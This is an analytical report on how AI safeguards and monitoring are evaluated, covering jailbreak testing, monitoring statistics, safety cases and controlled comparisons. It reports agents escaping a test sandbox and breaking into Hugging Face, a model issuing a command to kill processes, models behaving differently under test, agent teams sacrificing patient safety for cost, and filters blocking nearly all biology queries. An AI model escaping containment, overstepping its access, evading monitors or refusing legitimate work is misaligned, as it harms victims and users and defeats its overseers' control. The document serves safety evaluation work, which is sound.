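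Estimating harm from the effort needed to bypass safeguards requires a calculation like the one in the previous section. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an "uplift model" for doing this, which combines red-teaming results with tests of the AI system's dangerous capabilities and assumptions about attackers. Its example uses a hypothetical developer. Such an estimate can show what level of safeguard performance would be enough if the assumptions are right, but it does not measure any actual reduction in harm.

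None of the test results described here shows that refusal training or filters reduce harm. AISI gives a plausible account of how they might, even if attackers eventually get around them. The cost of building a model with a given capability falls over time, so others will eventually offer the same capability without safeguards. Strong defences on the most capable models can delay attackers' access to that capability, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. How much harm this prevents depends on whether they use that time.

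### Releasing or holding back a model

Developers don't know how much harm their safeguards will prevent when they decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how much can depend on a filter's test results.

In April Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that defend important software. It said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it said the safeguards were now robust enough and published several kinds of evidence.

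Anthropic tested the filters directly by setting them to block responses and giving Fable 5 a set of hacking tasks. The model made no progress on any of them, but nobody was trying to get around the filters. An outside partner sent individual harmful requests, with and without 30 jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. That test was also fixed, and developers had had a chance to prepare for the techniques because they were already public.

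Adaptive testing produced less certain results. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, while AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. If discoveries came at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates faster than about one every 330 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for one person.

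Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could detect and stop attackers before they could act at scale. The case for release therefore depended on monitoring as well as on the filters.

Three days after the launch, the government restricted the model over the bypass Amazon had found. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later examined both the original and the repaired safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it published no figures from their tests. The government's restriction and its testers' verdict are easier to reconcile if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says.

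Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards also affected legitimate users. At launch, it said they affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average and passed blocked requests to a less capable model. This figure can't be compared with the 0.05% from the earlier study, because a session can contain many queries and the new filters covered far more subjects.

The burden on biologists was also heavier than the average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August it introduced a retrained filter that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by allowing ordinary health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which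 left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It gave a number for the reduction in fallbacks but none for the harmful requests the new filter missed. Without both numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made the filter more accurate or just less strict.

One of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited help with developing advanced language models, was initially hidden from users. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden restrictions make over-refusal harder to measure, because a user who gets a poor answer may not know that a safeguard caused it.

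The pause on general releases that Amodei disclosed in November also depended on filter performance. Johnson quotes him as saying that it pushed back some launches. Because delaying a product costs money, the statement is strong evidence that the company takes filter performance seriously. But it includes no figure for the standard the filters had to meet or how far they fell short, so no one else can check the decision.

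A filter that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a model that helps attackers more, even if it stops the same share of them. Suppose a model's help adds two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and a filter stops 99% of attackers. If the next model's help adds ten points, the filter would have to stop 99.8% to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same, even if the number of attackers does not rise.

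## What is known about whether monitoring works?

Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Fable 5 depended partly on monitoring, which is also a main defence against AI agents that do damage nobody asked for. The public evidence that monitoring works is thinner than the evidence on filters, and much of it measures monitoring activity rather than how much harm is prevented.

### Four links

Monitoring prevents harm only if four things happen. The developer has to be watching the activity (coverage), and the monitor has to flag it (detection). A person or another program then has to judge the flag correctly (review), and someone has to close the account, stop the agent or warn the victim before the damage is done (response).

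If each link works 90% of the time, monitoring stops

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66, or 66% of cases.

The overall success rate of monitoring can never be higher than that of its weakest link. A company that monitors half of its traffic will stop at most half of the harmful cases, however good its detector is. If detection improves from 90% to 99% while the other links stay at 90%, the overall rate rises only from 66% to 72%.

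Multiplying the percentages gives the exact overall rate if each one is measured on the cases that reached that link. The detection rate, for example, must be the share of covered cases that the monitor flags. But a company may well measure the links separately, such as by testing its detector on invented attacks and its reviewers on a sample of old flags. Multiplying those figures assumes that cases that pass one link are no more likely than others to pass the next.

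Failures at different links are probably correlated, since a crude request for ransomware is easy for both the detector and the reviewer to recognise. Suppose there are four links, and all of them handle the easy half of cases correctly, but each has only an 80% chance of handling a case in the other half. Each link still averages 90%, but monitoring stops about 70% of cases. Four links that would each handle 90% of all cases could together stop as many as 90%, if they all fail on the same cases, or as few as 60%, if they each fail on different ones.

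The third of cases that monitoring fails to stop could also account for most of the harm, because skilled attackers are presumably harder to spot.

### A thousand harmful conversations in 100 million

Review is difficult mainly because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would then receive 950 harmful conversations mixed with about 100,000 harmless ones.

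| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

When the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 105,000.

If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, reviewing all the flags would take about 8,400 hours. If the flags came from a month's traffic, the company would need 56 full-time reviewers, each working 150 hours a month. If they came from a single day's traffic, it would need about 1,700.

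Having too few reviewers quickly slows the response to flags. With 40 reviewers instead of 56, the company could clear 72,000 flags a month, and the backlog would grow by about 29,000 a month. After three months, a new flag would wait about five weeks if the reviewers took flags in order. The monitor would still have a 95% detection rate, but many of the people it detected would have finished what they were doing before a reviewer saw the flag.

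Companies can reduce the number of flags that people must review by adding a second automatic check. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true flags and only 2% of the false ones. Reviewers would then receive about 2,900 flags, nearly a third of them true, and two people could handle a month's worth. The second check would also miss about 48 more cases, lowering the overall detection rate to about 90%. However, the 2% figure has to hold for conversations that the first monitor wrongly flagged, which are likely to be harder to classify. A second check that works much like the first may repeat its mistakes.

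A company can also let the monitor act without human review. This is fast, but in the example more than 99% of the people affected would be innocent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the monitor does. Briefly pausing one harmless conversation in a thousand may be tolerable, but closing all the accounts involved or reporting their owners to the police would not be.

### Bans and threat reports

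Developers mostly publish ban counts and threat reports about monitoring their users, which describe misuse that the company found and stopped. Anthropic publishes both. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of users who broke its rules.

A count of bans is evidence that a company is watching and responding, but the count can rise either because the company catches a larger share of misuse or because misuse grows. Suppose 10,000 people misuse a service one year and the company bans half of them. The next year, 20,000 people misuse it and the company bans 30%. Bans rise from 5,000 to 6,000, while the number of people misusing the service undetected rises from 5,000 to 14,000. A company whose monitoring deterred most would-be attackers might report fewer bans every year.

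Some bans are also mistakes. In the example of 100 million conversations, suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. If each conversation comes from a different user, the company would publish a total of 1,855 bans, made up of about 855 people who deserved it and 1,000 who didn't.

Even a count of correct bans wouldn't measure how much harm the bans prevented. A banned user may give up or move to another company's model, and may not have been capable of much harm anyway. OpenAI has said that the attackers it finds mostly use its models to speed up familiar methods and don't gain new abilities from them. If so, many of its bans slow attackers down without stopping them.

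Threat reports are more useful because they describe what the attackers did and sometimes whether they succeeded. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified targeted organisations. Monitoring detected the campaign and probably cut it short, but not before a few of the intrusions had succeeded.

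However, a threat report can include only misuse that somebody detected, and the company chooses which cases to publish. Threat reports therefore cannot show how often monitoring fails, and they resemble the isolated case reports that the FDA refused to consider from drug companies. They still help other companies and potential victims learn what to look for.

Cases that outsiders find independently would be better evidence of how much misuse a monitor detects. If victims and police reported 40 cases of misuse to a developer, and its monitor had already flagged 30 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of around 75%. The estimate would be too high if outsiders tend to notice the same obvious cases as the monitor.

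### Monitoring agents inside the company

Developers also monitor the AI agents they run internally for tasks such as writing code or taking part in tests. The main worry here is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its developers and users don't want.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with several layers. The first layer uses activation probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs, much like the probe in Anthropic's newest filter. The next layers are an AI reviewer, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. People handle the response. Layers make sense because real problems are rare, so checks that use few resources can cover everything and the more intensive ones can be kept for a small number of suspicious sessions.

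OpenAI's internal agent monitoring covers every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's strongest, and every training run in which such models learn by trial and error. Coverage was incomplete when two outside researchers began testing the monitoring in July 2026, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that it reached roughly 75% to 94% of some internal agent traffic. OpenAI later extended the coverage.

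OpenAI measures detection by running the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic and having people attack the system. Simulated attacks give a clear detection rate because the testers know which sessions are harmful, but only for the kinds of attack that somebody thought of. Recorded incidents are real, but someone noticed them, so they may be easier to detect than the ones nobody has found.

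Audits can find problems the monitor missed if they are common enough. If auditors read 10,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged sessions are harmful. A company with a million sessions a month could still be missing about 300 harmful ones each month. In the earlier example with 100 million conversations, an auditor would have to read about two million unflagged conversations, on average, to find one that was harmful.

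A test from July 2026 shows how much can depend on the choice of cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods, because the model had taken actions that nobody wanted. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews a session as a whole, since a series of steps can be harmful together even if each looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

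OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. Low severity is a reasonable rating for the damage the command did, but less so for the damage it could have done.

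This is decent evidence that the new safeguards would catch a repeat of known problems, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones, because OpenAI had used the failures it observed to develop its tests and safeguards. The company also notes that the model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay, so some replays may have given the monitor nothing to catch. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, which is reassuring only to the extent that its monitoring would have detected one.

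Letting the user review the flag is quick and avoids a central backlog. But the user wants the task finished and may approve the agent's actions too readily, especially after several false alarms. OpenAI said the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it was working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

Speed matters more with agents than with chatbots because an agent can do damage within seconds. OpenAI also offers monitoring for agents that outside developers build. According to its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for the review. The monitor can stop the conversation when it finds a possible problem. If the agent has already sent confidential data to the wrong person, stopping the conversation prevents further mistakes but does not get the data back.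 OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and tells developers to keep using other safeguards.

In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) proposed in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test monitoring claim by claim. The first three claims to test are that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent acting outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The third matters because companies often build monitors from their own internal models. If the agent and the monitor have similar flaws, the monitor may fail in the same situations where the agent misbehaves.

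Separate claims make it easier to see where monitoring is weak. But monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out measures that contain the damage, such as blocking an agent's actions. Their tests could therefore show that someone would notice a rogue agent, but not that anyone would stop it in time.

### The alert before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's most serious known failure of this kind involved several of the links. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

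One problem was that the system OpenAI now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning did not cover the tests. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had also disabled certain safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could really do. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitoring system would have spotted the early signs and alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

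That conclusion is plausible, but it comes from looking back at one known incident. It also concerns detection, and an earlier alert had failed to prevent the break-in. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced the activity to the agents, but those on call decided that the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents going online without permission.

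The people who received the alert may have found it easy to discount because the agents were supposed to be hacking, so suspicious activity was normal. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and it plans to centralise and strengthen how it handles incidents. A day's warning is probably enough time to shut down a test if the people who receive it are willing to do it.

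## What would an adequate test of a mitigation look like?

Most of the tests described so far count how many attacks a safeguard stops. Few compare the same model with and without the safeguard, so most don't show how much of the result the safeguard caused. Drug companies have had to answer the same kind of question about their drugs since 1970, and many of their methods would also work for AI.

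Suppose a developer has built a filter to stop people with no hacking experience from using its model to break into company networks. To test the filter, the developer sets up practice networks and hires beginners to attack them with the model's help.

### A drug trial's design, applied to a filter

The developer should first write down its claim and planned analysis, as drug companies do under the US FDA's rule on drug trials, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010). This requirement carries over to AI almost unchanged. The claim should be specific enough that a test could show it to be false, such as "The filter at least halves the share of beginners who break into a practice network within 40 hours" rather than "The filter makes our model safer." Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, wants developers to register such plans before they decide on release,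 so that they can't choose the criteria after seeing the results.

The claim must also be about one fixed product, as with drugs. AI systems have many settings, and according to the security non-profit NTI (2026), changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change its score. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting separately on each major way a model is offered, because one model may come with several sets of safeguards. Keeping the product fixed is harder than in a drug trial because developers keep updating their filters, and a filter that the developer retrains every week will be a different product by the end of the trial.

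In a test of a filter, the control is the same model without the filter. The 2025 position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* examined leading companies' disclosures and found that they rarely evaluate models both with and without mitigations. A filter is easy to switch off, but refusal training is part of the model, so the developer has to keep a separate version that never had it, and the two versions may differ in other ways. There is also no real placebo, because a tester who gets a refusal knows that a safeguard is present. Real attackers would know too, and some would give up, but paid testers have a reason to keep going.

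A test of a safeguard needs requests that are really harmful, just as a trial of a heart drug needs patients with heart disease. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of supposedly harmful prompts. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A high success rate on such prompts reveals little about safety. The developer also needs testers who resemble real attackers, but it cannot recruit criminals. Beginners are fairly easy to find, but a test of defences against a foreign intelligence service would have to use stand-ins.

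The developer should assign the beginners to the two versions at random, since otherwise the more skilled ones might all get the same version. Random assignment works well with hundreds of people, but expert attackers are scarce. If ten experts are split into two groups, one brilliant attacker can decide the result. Each expert could attack both versions instead, but would then use what they learned from one against the other.

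Someone then has to judge the results without knowing which version produced them. This is simple in the practice networks, because a tester either gets in or doesn't. It is harder when graders have to decide whether an answer is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers 50% of the time, and an automated grader correctly judges about 80% of each system's answers. With the first system the grader mostly misses harmful answers, and with the second it mostly flags harmless ones. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, so the first system wrongly looks much safer. Hiding the system's name would not fix this, because the answers themselves cause the errors. The developer would have to measure how often the grader makes each kind of error on each version.

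A test also needs to define its outcome, including how many tries each attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if at least one of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the older one had a single answer per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A developer could similarly make a safeguard look effective by allowing attackers more tries without it than with it.

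Finally, the developer has to plan the analysis and recruit enough people. If 10% of beginners would break in without the filter, about 430 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 5%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. Detecting changes in rarer failures requires larger samples. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each version. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, would detect that fall less than a quarter of the time.

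Even a trial that met all these conditions would measure break-ins to practice networks, which are a surrogate for the real thing.

### Attackers learn and diseases don't

A drug trial is an imperfect model for testing safeguards against misuse, mainly because attackers read the test reports and change their methods when something stops working. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic, but they don't adapt deliberately in response to trial results.

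Test results go out of date quickly. Amazon's researchers found a bypass in Fable 5 that led to government restrictions three days after launch. A six-month trial could end up measuring a filter's performance against attacks that nobody uses any more.

Attackers also share what they find. The statistics of drug trials assume that one patient's recovery doesn't change the next patient's chances, but a tester who discovers a universal jailbreak can pass it to everyone else. The developer could allow for this by putting testers into teams that share discoveries and randomly assigning whole teams. Then 400 people in teams of 20 would provide only 20 largely independent results, so the trial would need many more people.

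Publishing a detailed report of successful attacks shows attackers how to get past the mitigation, whereas drug companies can publish a trial's methods in full without making the disease worse. Outside reviewers may therefore need confidential access to the results.

If a developer trains its filter on the attacks that testers used and then repeats the same test, the score will improve even if the filter is no better against other attacks. So testers have to keep some of the attacks hidden from the people who build the filter.

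Most of these problems concern misuse. When an agent does damage by mistake, nobody is searching for a way around the safeguard, so ordinary trial methods work better than they do for misuse. The exception is a model that changes its behavior when it detects that it is being tested.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute published principles for safeguard evaluation that account for attackers who learn and set out a five-step process.

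1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve. It can start from its own policies. A ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
2. It lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters, stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers away from the model altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time.
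3. It gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can come from red-teaming the whole system or its parts, from fixed sets of prompts, or from automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. It plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were adequate at launch.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and writes a justification. The Institute sees value in sharing this with outsiders for criticism and publishing a redacted version.

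The five steps resemble drug law in requiring a specific claim and outside scrutiny, and regular reassessment suits a threat that keeps changing. But the steps do not include a comparison with the unprotected model, and they let the developer decide how much evidence is enough. A developer could therefore complete all five conscientiously and still release a model on weak evidence.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

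The last of those steps calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at the Institute, wrote one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm.

The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has completed after each hour of work. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. The red-teamers earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, so they have good reason to try hard.

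A separate test covers account bans, because constantly banning the red team would interrupt its search for jailbreaks. In the main test, a tester who would have been banned keeps the account, but the time it would take to open a new one is added to the record. A second team works out that time by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks.

The developer then estimates how much this extra effort reduces the danger. The central assumption is that safeguards only slow attackers down. If getting past them takes two weeks for every week of useful work with the assistant, an attacker gets as far in 12 weeks as they would in four with an unprotected assistant.

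Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 novices a year attempt an attack and that each gives up after 12 weeks.

| | Useful weeks with the assistant | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 12 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 4 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The safeguards prevent 0.5 attacks a year. Compared with having no assistant, the protected assistant still adds 0.05 attacks a year, or one every 20 years. If the developer has set its limit at 0.1 additional attacks a year, it can release the assistant.

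Now suppose real attackers are faster than the red team and need only one week of evasion for each useful week, which gives them six useful weeks. If their chance of success is then 0.2%, the assistant adds 0.15 attacks a year and exceeds the limit, so a modest error in one estimate has reversed the decision.

Someone may also find a universal jailbreak after release. Under Clymer and colleagues' approach, the developer keeps testing and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month. That is fast enough in their example simulation, where risk doesn't pass the limit until three months after the safeguards collapse because attackers still need time to use the assistant's help. A month would be much too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and they say their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

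This method's main strength is that it connects a test score to harm. It also makes disagreements easier to locate, since a critic can dispute the number of attempts or the evasion time and recalculate. But most of the connection is expert judgement. Experts estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed. They also judge whether the test requests are representative and whether the model's simplifications are cautious enough. In the 1970s, the FDA refused to accept doctors' opinions in place of controlled studies of Protamide. A safety case built this way is better than those opinions because its reasoning is explicit, but nobody has observed the calculated reduction in harm.

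The result also depends on how much risk existed before the release. If attackers could already use a rival's equally capable assistant that had no safeguards, the expected number of attacks would be 0.6 per year even if this developer released nothing. Its own assistant would then add no risk, even without safeguards. If regulators looked only at added risk, every company could excuse its own lack of safeguards by pointing to the least careful company.

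### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Developers often report that testers found no successful attacks. If there were no successful attacks in n independent trials, the attack success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three).

The rule follows from asking how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 trials and a failure rate of 0.1%,

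0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

so a filter that fails 0.1% of the time would pass the whole test only about once in 20 attempts. Any filter with a higher rate would pass less often. To get the limit down to 0.001%, the developer would need 300,000 clean trials.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. That is just as important for AI, where a careless grader can miss harmful answers and report that there were none.

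The trials must also be independent, which prompts seldom are, because test designers often write a few templates and vary the wording. Suppose the 3,000 prompts consist of 120 templates with 25 variants each. If all variants of a template succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run only 120 trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. If the correlation between variants is only 0.1, the usual statistical correction gives the equivalent of about 880 trials and a limit of roughly 0.34%.

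Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the one before, has run only one trial. Expert attacks can still be good evidence. Suppose a team of experts would find a serious weakness in 90% of inadequate systems but in only 10% of adequate ones. If a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is inadequate, one failed attack by the team lowers that estimate to 10%, and a second independent failure lowers it to about 1%. Fixed prompts can provide much weaker evidence when failures are rare. If a system is equally likely to fail 0.1% or 0.05% of the time, 520 fixed prompts without a failure lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

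Interpreting these figures depends on knowing how good the experts are. Kaur recommends having them attack a system with a known weakness, which works like a positive control in a laboratory. If they can't break that system, their failure to break the new one is little evidence that it is secure. Kaur says companies often have suitable systems but almost never report how the attackers did against them. Anthropic's tests of its newest filter design came close to including such a control, because testers in a similar programme had broken the original design.

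Even 3,000 independent trials provide very little evidence about a new kind of attack, because the rule of three applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the test. If every test prompt was in plain text and someone then discovers that hiding a request in an image works half the time, the filter's failure rate against that attack is 50%. The calculation was still correct for plain-text attacks, but testing more of them would not have exposed this weakness.

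A developer can get some evidence about new attacks by holding back whole families of known ones, such as role-play or translation. With ten families, it might train the filter on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each has been held back once. But each family counts as only one trial. If the filter withstood all ten, up to 26% of further families could still defeat it, at 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes future attacks will resemble past ones as much as the past ones resemble each other.

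### Removing one safeguard at a time

Developers usually rely on several safeguards together. The simplest way to find out whether each one contributes is to remove one safeguard at a time and see how many more attacks succeed. The FDA likewise requires drug makers to show that each ingredient in a combination drug contributes.

Suppose a model has refusal training, an input filter and an output filter. Testers send 1,000 harmful requests, of which 900 are crude and 100 are disguised. Each safeguard stops most of the crude requests. The disguised ones get past refusal training every time, the input filter 80% of the time and the output filter 50% of the time.

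| Safeguards in place | Requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 190 |
| Input filter only | 260 |
| Output filter only | 140 |
| All three | 42 |
| All except refusal training | 58 |
| All except the input filter | 59 |
| All except the output filter | 98 |

A developer that tested each safeguard separately might multiply the failure rates and get 0.19 × 0.26 × 0.14 ≈ 0.007, or about 7 requests in 1,000. The true figure is six times as high because the failures are correlated. The requests that get past refusal training are mostly the disguised ones, which the filters are also more likely to miss.

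Refusal training stops 81% of requests when used alone, but removing it from the full set of mitigations lets through only 16 more requests, because the filters catch most of what it would have stopped. The output filter contributes the most.

Removing one safeguard at a time can also mislead. If two filters do exactly the same job, removing either one makes no difference, so a developer might conclude that both are useless. Removing both would eliminate the protection they provide. Testing every combination avoids this mistake. Three safeguards have eight combinations, including none, but five have 32, so developers with many layers would have to choose which combinations to test.

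The table also assumes that attackers keep sending the same mixture of requests. Once they learn that disguises work, they will stop sending crude requests. Refusal training would stop none of the disguised requests, and 400 of every 1,000 would get through all three safeguards. Testers therefore need time to develop new attacks against each combination of safeguards. Replaying old prompts would show only how much each safeguard contributed against earlier attacks.

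### A controlled comparison of AI teams

Researchers have already run controlled tests of some mitigations. Groups of AI agents can act less safely than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several plausible remedies for this problem, comparing a team with each remedy to an otherwise identical team without it.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The researchers made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract many views and avoid misinformation, which were again impossible to achieve together. The standard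 team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers tested five models, assigned the set-ups at random and ran each about 30 times per model.

On the sepsis task, a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

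Many sensible remedies did not reliably help. Having agents review each other's work made little difference, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The table shows the average percentage-point gain in safety score over the standard team for some other changes.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26.4 | 1.5 |
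| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent in place of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a safety lead and a written specification are effective, but only the combination worked reliably on both tasks. The lead alone barely helped on the news recommender, where even the combination left Claude Opus 4.6 eight points short of a single agent.

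The results also show why developers need to test safeguards together, since nobody could have worked out the combined effects from the separate tests. On the sepsis task, the separate gains from the lead and the specification add up to 41.6 points, but using both gained only 31.8. On the news task, using both gained slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, though that difference could be chance.

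The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the sepsis task, adding a safety lead raised the score of Mythos Preview teams by 79 points but left the score of Claude Opus 4.1 teams unchanged. A regulator who relied on evidence from one model to judge a mitigation on its successor could greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect.

This experiment is much closer to a drug trial than most tests of AI safeguards are. It has random assignment, a proper control and an outcome that a computer can calculate. The researchers also tested a single agent with added safety instructions, to check whether a remedy helped only by reminding agents about safety. The study's explanation of the results is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each agent leaves problems for others to fix. Their evidence comes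 partly from an AI model that read the transcripts. It had to support its judgements with quotations, but it was not blind to how each run had ended. On the news task, the behaviours it recorded explained little of the gap.

The safety scores are also limited because software can catch every case of sepsis by treating every patient, so the researchers measured costs as well. The study can't show how many real patients a safety lead would protect, because the patient records were test data, or whether it would help other companies' models, because all the agents were Claude models.

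### Matching the evidence to the harm

Requiring a full controlled trial of every safeguard would be excessive. A filter meant to block rude jokes needs less evidence than one meant to keep people from building a biological weapon. One way to set the requirements is to ask for more evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe. In the scheme below, each row adds to the requirements in the rows above it.

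| Possible harm | Example | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to reverse | Offensive text | A fixed test of how many harmful and harmless requests the safeguard blocks |
| Serious for individuals | Fraud, or an agent that leaks private data | A controlled comparison with and without the safeguard, and a count of actual harm after release |
| Severe for many people | An attack on a power company | Several independent expert attacks, tests that remove each safeguard, and a safety case that outsiders review |
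| Catastrophic or irreversible | A pandemic | A randomised uplift study of the model with and without safeguards on a harmless substitute task, and a tested plan for cutting off access quickly |

Existing proposals cover parts of an adequate test. *AI Security Leaderboard* sets out a minimal standard that requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a fixed list of readily available jailbreaks. Several leading models do not meet even this standard. It would be a sensible minimum for the severe and catastrophic rows, but passing it is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would show whether a model's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. These would be a useful addition because a safeguard that stops a lone beginner may not stop a criminal gang.

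Severity can also determine how certain a regulator needs to be. If a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it should allow release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 in 100. For a regulator that starts with even odds, Kaur calculates that 915 clean trials are enough if an unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes about 92,000. Three failed attacks by the expert teams in the earlier example would also be enough, provided the teams are as good as assumed and work independently.

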